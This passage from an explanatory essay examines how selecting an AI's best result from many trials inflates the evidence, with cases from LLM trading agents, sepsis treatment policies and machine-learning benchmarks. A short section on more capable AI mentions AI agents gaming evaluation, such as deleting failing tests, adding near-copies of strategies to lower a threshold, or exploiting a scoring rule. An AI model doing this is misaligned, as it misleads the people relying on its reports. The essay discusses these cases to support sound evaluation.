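Xu and colleagues give the example of testing four prompts with three memory settings, which makes 12 versions. On six months of data, the best of 12 independent, worthless versions would show a Sharpe ratio of about 2.4. If researchers ran each version five times and reported the best single run, the expected best of the 60 results could reach 3.3. Real versions overlap, so the true figures would be lower. But short tests are common, and of ten studies with real prices and complete dates, eight had no test covering a full, unbroken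 year.

Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, retested FinMem and a similar agent, FinAgent, with a system called FINSABER. They first used the same six months as earlier work, starting in October 2022. FinMem's reported Sharpe ratio for trading Tesla shares was 2.68, but the new runs produced 0.93 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.40 with GPT-4o.

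They then extended the test to 2004–2024 and chose shares from historical S&P 500 lists, including companies that later left the stock exchange. These are the average Sharpe ratios:

| | Five random shares at a time | Shares that had recently risen |
|---|---|---|
| Buying and holding | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Simple statistical forecast (ARIMA) | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| FinAgent | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| FinMem | −0.25 | 0.03 |

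In years when the S&P 500 rose by at least 20%, buying and holding had a ratio of 0.61, compared with 0.12 for FinAgent and −0.19 for FinMem. In years when it fell by at least 20%, both agents also did worse than buying and holding. Neither had a statistically significant alpha.

As in Gençay's tests, memory cannot explain the poor results. But FINSABER tested two designs with models that are now old, so its results may not apply to newer agents.

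Zhang's project used stricter rules. A language model may propose a strategy, but separate code tests it in three periods and can use the last period only once. In its thirteenth search for strategies on one fund, the model found a rule that sold same-day insurance against falls in the Nasdaq-100 on certain Mondays and Tuesdays. The rule had a Sharpe ratio of 2.94 in the first period, 3.34 in the second and 0.26 in the third, so Zhang rejected it. The last period lasted only six months, so its Sharpe ratio has a standard error of 1.4. The low result could be bad luck, although a rule that sells insurance also carries a risk of rare, large losses that its past results may not show.

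Comparing a trading rule with its opposite can expose some false discoveries without more data. Zhang tested 232 simple rules for trading exchange-traded funds, and four passed the first stage. Some of these bought after prices had fallen for 20 days, and others after prices had risen for 20 days. Since opposite conditions worked equally well, the profits probably came from owning funds while the market was rising. Zhang tested three of the four rules on later data, and all three failed.

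### Could these tests have missed moderate skill?

Gençay's tests could easily have missed an agent with moderate skill. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 would exceed a threshold of 1.21 on five years of data only about 9% of the time. If each of the 37 searches with the check had contained one such strategy and faced that threshold, we would expect about three to pass. One passed, and the difference is well within the range of chance.

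The final test was not much more sensitive. In the November study, the intervals for later Sharpe ratios typically extended 0.9 on either side of the estimate. With four years of new data, a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 would be distinguishable from zero only 22% of the time. Gençay also never included a strategy known to have a real advantage, so he could not measure how often the check rejects good strategies.

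But the tests would have detected the very high ratios that some studies of trading agents report. A strategy with a true ratio of 2 would exceed the threshold of 1.21 about 96% of the time, and its ratio on the later data would be distinguishable from zero even more often. Gençay's agents evidently did not find such strategies regularly, at least among large US companies and with the signals they could choose from.

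The objection about short tests applies less to FINSABER because it covers 20 years. The standard error of a single Sharpe ratio over that period is about 0.22, although the agents' results for individual shares are noisier and overlap.

### Have any agents made money in live markets?

Some agents already trade with real money. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, report on two groups of agents that their company operated. In the first, 3,505 users funded accounts that traded 12 highly speculative cryptocurrencies for 21 days. Only 16% of the accounts made a profit. Each trade cost 2.3%, and the contest periodically eliminated the weakest currency, so conditions were unusually bad for any trader.

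The second group of agents traded cryptocurrency contracts at live prices from June 2026, mostly with simulated money. By late July, it had lost $148,000 before fees. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. Users set much of the agents' behavior, including how much risk to take, so the losses reflect those choices as well as the models' decisions.

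Bracket22, a one-person investment firm, uses AI agents to test strategies over the weekend and argue against one another's ideas. According to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), its founder says the agents cost $30,000 to $40,000 a year, while his previous fund cost about $5 million. He trades only his own money and has not disclosed his returns.

The best evidence of skill comes from Chen and Pu's *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026). Every night from April 2025, they asked a leading US model to search the web and score each of about 1,000 large US companies. They recorded the scores before the market opened, so there was no look-ahead bias. A portfolio of the 20 highest-scoring companies, updated each morning, gained about 50% in nine months, while an index of all the companies gained 26%. The portfolio's Sharpe ratio was 2.43, and its alpha was 0.18% a day, with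 a t-statistic of 2.46.

These returns were calculated rather than earned in a funded account, but the companies are easy to trade and estimated costs were less than a tenth of the alpha. Selection bias is a larger concern. The advantage faded quickly when Chen and Pu included more companies, the lowest-scoring companies did not do worse than the market, and across all companies the scores had almost no correlation with the next day's returns. This pattern is consistent with a real ability to identify only the very best companies, but also with choosing the most successful of several portfolios.

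A t-statistic of 2.46 corresponds to a p-value of 1.4%, which a Bonferroni correction for four independent portfolios would raise above 5%. Chen and Pu tested scores for several time horizons and portfolios of several sizes, although these overlap a lot. Another year of nightly scores would help settle the question. If the strategy's true Sharpe ratio is close to 2.43, the extra data should raise the Sharpe ratio's t-statistic from about 2.1 to 3.2.

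## Does the precedent apply to AI proposals outside finance?

Gençay's experiments are about trading, but *What survives honest evaluation?* argues that selection inflates the results of any AI agent that searches for solutions and reports its own best one. A hospital might ask an AI for a better way to treat a dangerous infection, or a delivery company might ask for better routes. Both have years of records to test the proposals on. But unlike prices, these records show only the results of the decisions people actually made.

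### Judging a new policy by reweighting old records

Off-policy evaluation judges a new policy from records of decisions made under an old one. It often relies on reweighting, which counts a record more heavily if the new policy would make that decision more often than the old policy did.

Suppose doctors randomly give a high dose to 20% of patients and a low dose to 80%, and a new policy would give each dose to half of patients. Each high-dose patient then gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5, and each low-dose patient gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625. The weighted average of their outcomes estimates the average outcome under the new policy.

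Uneven weights make the estimate less precise, because it depends heavily on fewer patients. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision as the weighted data. It equals the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 100 patients in this example, it is 100² ÷ 156.25, or 64.

Patients often need a series of decisions, and the weights for those decisions multiply. Each such dosing decision reduces the effective sample size to 64% of its previous value, so after ten in a row, 10,000 patients provide about as much information as 115.

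Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, encountered this problem with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They trained a program on intensive-care records to recommend fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received exactly the recommended treatment throughout. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy of always making the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

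Reweighting also requires the records to include everything that affected both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes. By one estimate, never giving either treatment was the best policy. That estimate relied only on patients who had received neither treatment, and they were less sick to begin with. The trained program also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all of these patients aggressively and many had died, so the program had almost no data on what happens without treatment.

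Gottesman and colleagues also examined a simpler check that other researchers had used. Patients survived more often when their actual doses were close to the program's recommendations, but this is weak evidence for the program because the same was true of a policy that chose doses at random and of one that never treated anyone.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes treatments that doctors might choose, and a separate numerical model picks the one with the best predicted outcome. On 500 held-out patients, the estimated improvement over doctors was 0.214 on a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. The effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient carried two-thirds of the total weight.

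The estimate therefore depends mostly on another model, which predicts the outcomes missing from the records. The interval leaves out the uncertainty from fitting that model. The same evaluation method gave one comparison policy a value of 1.136, which is better than if every patient had survived. Pei and colleagues disclose these problems and say their figures are not treatment effects.

### A thousand worthless policies

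Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 policies that are all exactly as good as current practice, and the errors in measuring them are independent. Outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. If 10,000 records show what would have happened under every policy, each estimate has a standard error of 1 ÷ √10,000, or 0.01. The expected best of 1,000 is 3.26 standard errors, so the winner looks about 0.03 better than it is. With fewer usable records, the error grows:

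| Evidence | Equivalent number of records | Standard error | How much too good the winner looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every outcome visible | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Outcomes visible only for actions taken | 100 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Past crises | 20 | 0.22 | 0.73 |

If the outcome is length of hospital stay, with a standard deviation of five days, an error of 0.03 is about four hours and an error of 0.33 is more than a day and a half. The last row is optimistic because it assumes that all 20 crises are relevant and that the records show how every policy would have worked in each of them.

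As with backtests, the amount of data matters much more than the number of trials. Ten policies judged on the equivalent of 100 records produce an expected error of 0.16, almost five times the error from 1,000 policies judged on 10,000 fully visible records.

A search on logged data also favours policies whose performance is hard to estimate. Suppose half of the 1,000 policies can each be tested on the equivalent of 10,000 records and the other half on only 100. The policy with the best estimated result will almost certainly come from the second half, because the errors in those estimates are ten times as large. Policies usually have few relevant records because they differ from past practice, so the search tends to select unusual policies even if they have no merit.

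Gottesman and colleagues therefore recommend considering only policies close to what doctors already do. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) applies a similar idea during the search, balancing a policy's expected benefit against how strong the evidence from reweighted, held-out data is likely to be. Both approaches can exclude unfamiliar ideas, and finding such ideas may be the main reason to ask an advanced AI.

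### Predicting the missing outcomes

Many researchers avoid reweighting by fitting a model that predicts the outcome of every possible action, then scoring the new policy on those predictions. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) identified 55 papers from ten years of the journal *Management Science* that had used data to choose a better policy and reported the improvement. The reported improvement came from a model's predictions in 53 of them, and from the same model that had chosen the policy in 35.

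A search for the best predicted outcome tends to find actions whose outcomes the model overestimates, which inflates the estimated improvement. Checking the chosen action with a second model fitted to separate data does not always help. For example, suppose a drug's benefit rises steadily to 100 at nine-tenths of the maximum dose, then drops to zero at the maximum. A straight line starting from zero fits most doses fairly well, but it predicts a benefit of 95 at the maximum dose. A search would choose that dose, which has no benefit. A line fitted to different patients would give about the same wrong prediction.

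Bastani and colleagues also simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They designed the simulation so that no assignment could do better than a random one, but the usual method still produced an estimated employment gain of about 60%. Published studies of real refugees had reported gains of 22–75%. The simulation does not prove those gains false. One of the teams responded with new estimates that do not rely on predicted outcomes, and Bastani and colleagues describe these as rigorous evidence of gains.

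### Is finance harder or easier than other fields?

Real improvements are harder to detect in trading than in many other fields because they are small compared with the noise. The moving-average rule from the first section earns an average of 0.04 standard deviations a day, so it needs 2,500 days of data to have an even chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2. A treatment that improves outcomes by 0.2 standard deviations would need only 100 patients, if the hospital could observe their outcomes under that treatment and already knew the usual outcome.

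Competitors remove a trading strategy's profits by copying it, but a better sepsis treatment doesn't stop working because other hospitals adopt it. Human bodies also change more slowly than markets, although a hospital's equipment and mix of patients may change quickly. Some other fields are more like finance. Criminals adapt to fraud filters, and a shortcut fills with traffic if every delivery van takes it.

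But trading has practical advantages for anyone who wants to test a proposal:

| | Small share trades | Delivery routes | Hospital treatment | Response to a rare crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do records show the results of other choices? | Mostly | Partly, through traffic data | No | No |
| Typical wait for a result | A day | Hours or days | Weeks or months | Years |
| Cost of a small trial | A little money | Some late parcels | Possible harm to patients | Usually impossible to run |
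| Do other people's reactions reduce the benefit? | Often | Sometimes | Rarely | Often |

The poor results of trading agents therefore do not show that AI will have few good ideas in medicine. But a hospital would find it harder than an investor to identify the good ideas from old records alone.

### Why did machine-learning test sets hold up?

The strongest counterexample to finance's experience comes from machine learning. For years, researchers compared image-recognition programs on the same few test sets and used the scores to decide what to try next, which should have caused something like backtest overfitting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested for this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for two popular benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

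Accuracy on the new images fell by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 for ImageNet, but the ranking of the programs hardly changed. AlexNet, an early program, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet, while the best program dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Later programs lost slightly less than earlier ones. If reuse had caused the fall, they should have lost more, since their designers had seen more test results. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder.

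*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) studied 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants could repeatedly see their scores on one part of the test data, but a hidden part decided the final ranking. Even among the best entries, any overfitting typically inflated accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most exceptions were competitions that had very small test sets or did not divide the data at random. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says its authors were "deeply surprised" by such findings.

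The expected-best formula explains much of this result. With 50,000 test images, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 0.19 percentage points. The best of a million equally good, independent programs would therefore be expected to score less than one point above its true accuracy, whereas accuracy rose 26 points from AlexNet to the best program. In trading, the best of a million worthless strategies would have an expected Sharpe ratio of 2.18 on five years of data, which is higher than most real strategies can achieve.

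The formula assumes that researchers do not use earlier scores to design later programs. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that if they do, a large test set gives much less protection in the worst case. On a test with 10,000 yes-or-no questions, the best of 1,000 sets of random answers would score about 51.6%. But a contestant could reverse the answers in every set that scored below half, then answer each question by a majority vote of all 1,000 sets. She would score about 60% without knowing the subject.

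Ordinary researchers do not work like this, and the tests they used also limited the damage. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that reusing a test set does less harm when the programs being tested are similar, presumably because programs that make the same mistakes also benefit from the same luck, as correlated trading strategies do. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) found that reuse also does less harm when each question has many possible answers, as in ImageNet, which has 1,000.

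Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested another explanation, that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words. One AI agent used validation scores to develop a model. A second agent then tried to reproduce the model's performance from only the training data and a summary of the method. Summaries of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words) were enough to reproduce most of the performance on eight varied tasks. A summary that short can hold little information about the peculiarities of the validation data.

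The researchers then gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximize the score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the resulting model did over 10% better on the validation data than on new data. This advantage disappeared when a second agent worked from a short summary, so checking results this way can expose overfitting.

Short descriptions would offer much less protection against overfitting for trading strategies, because a worthless strategy can also be short. "Buy on the 11th business day and hold for four days" was the best rule found in a search on random prices. By the formula Bertran and colleagues use, a search through 8,800 rules on five years of daily prices could overstate a rule's success rate by up to about seven percentage points. A real strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.63 makes money on only about 51.6% of days, so luck could easily hide its advantage.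 Short descriptions protect machine-learning benchmarks partly because the test sets are large and the improvements are easy to measure.

More recent work also suggests limits to the good news. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for the best training settings and found that over-searching did some harm in about 40% of them. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that a test is easier to exploit when it has several criteria, such as survival, cost and length of stay in a hospital.

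Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of existing models, then using the feedback to build a final entry. When they could see each result that no earlier entry had matched or beaten on every task, they produced a false winner, an entry that came first on the reused test data but not on held-out data, in 95% of trials on average. When they saw only new records in a single overall score, the rate was 49%. These were deliberate attacks, and they leave open how often ordinary development has the same effect.

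### What if the AI is more capable than its evaluators?

A more capable AI can run more trials, but this alone has a limited effect. In the example with the equivalent of 100 records, testing a billion worthless policies instead of 1,000 raises the best-scoring policy's expected overstatement from 0.33 to 0.61.

Knowledge of the test can do more damage, as the majority-vote trick shows, and the AI may have learned about the test data before the search began. Both sepsis studies used MIMIC-III, a hospital database. Researchers have published work on it for years, and current models were presumably trained on some of that work. A proposal could therefore be overfit to those patients even if the trial ledger contains only one trial.

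An AI might also exploit the scoring rule. Gençay compares adding near-copies of a strategy to lower the threshold for ruling out luck with coding agents deleting a failing test instead of fixing the program. In other fields, an AI rewarded for good track records might find policies that look safe only because their rare disasters have not happened yet.

Another risk, Pei and colleagues warn, is that people can mistake a fluent explanation for evidence that a treatment works. Their system chooses the treatment before a language model writes the explanation, so the explanation cannot affect the choice. That order doesn't make the explanation good evidence for the treatment, since published explanations added almost nothing to the case for stock-market predictors that already had good records.

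But a more capable AI may also have better ideas, and then its best result deserves more trust. Suppose each estimate again has a standard error of 0.1. If the true effects of the proposals vary with a standard deviation of only 0.02, shrinkage leaves about 4% of the best proposal's apparent benefit. If the standard deviation is 0.2, it leaves 80%. The best of 1,000 proposals would then appear to improve outcomes by about 0.7 and actually improve them by almost 0.6.

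A complete trial ledger helps tell these cases apart. In the second case, the measured results would have a spread of 0.22, more than twice what luck alone would produce. But with logged data, a wide spread can also come from differences between patients that the records don't capture. The policy of never treating sepsis looked good partly for this reason, so a large apparent effect does not prove that the AI has found something valuable.

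### Which of finance's safeguards would work elsewhere?

A trial ledger works in any field if every test must go through a system the AI does not control. Knowing what counts as a trial is harder with hospital records than with prices. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups with similar measurements before training their program. When they repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the new programs agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. Repeating this step and keeping the best program adds trials, and so does trying several evaluation methods and reporting the most favourable result.

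Advance registration is also easier to use in trading, where a registered strategy can be tested on new prices as they arrive. New hospital records still show only the results of the treatments doctors chose. If doctors never choose the proposed treatment, more records will provide no direct evidence about it.

Banks use independent experts to check their models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US regulators, replaced guidance from 2011. It recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get a model changed. It also recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes. Banks should generally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need can start earlier if it takes precautions such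 as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

The guidance is not binding, and the Federal Reserve expects it to matter mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", leaving banks to choose suitable controls. A pricing formula that an AI agent discovers might therefore fall under the guidance even though the agent does not. KPMG reports that the regulators plan to request information about AI models, including generative and agentic AI.

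Effective challenge would also be difficult if the AI understood the subject better than the people checking it. They might not be able to judge its reasoning, but they could still control the data, count the trials and run the final test, because none of these tasks requires knowing why a proposal works.

A small trial of a proposal provides the evidence that logged data lack. Suppose a hospital randomly assigns patients to the new policy or to usual care. With 144 patients in each group, it has an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 0.33 standard deviations. In the earlier example, testing 1,000 worthless policies on 10,000 old records could easily make one look that much better than it is. The trial has no such selection bias if the hospital tests only one policy.

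Loss limits are harder to apply in medicine than in finance. A fund can risk 1% of its money on a new strategy and stop after a set loss, although a sudden crash can take it past the limit. A hospital can also stop a trial early, but it cannot reverse the harm already done. In the data used by Gottesman and colleagues, 21% of patients died. If a new policy raised this to 26%, the hospital would need about 265 patients for an even chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2, and about 13 more would have died than under usual care. Deaths can also occur weeks after treatment, so the hospital might have treated many more patients by the time it noticed the increase.

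A small trial can also miss rare problems and those that appear only at scale. If a hospital uses a policy 300 times without a disaster, it can be 95% confident only that disasters happen in less than about 1% of uses. A new route may save time for ten vans but cause a traffic jam when a thousand use it. A government usually cannot test its response to a rare crisis beforehand. It can run a simulation, but the simulation has to predict the results of actions that nobody has taken, and an AI searching for the best response may choose one that looks good only because the simulation is wrong.
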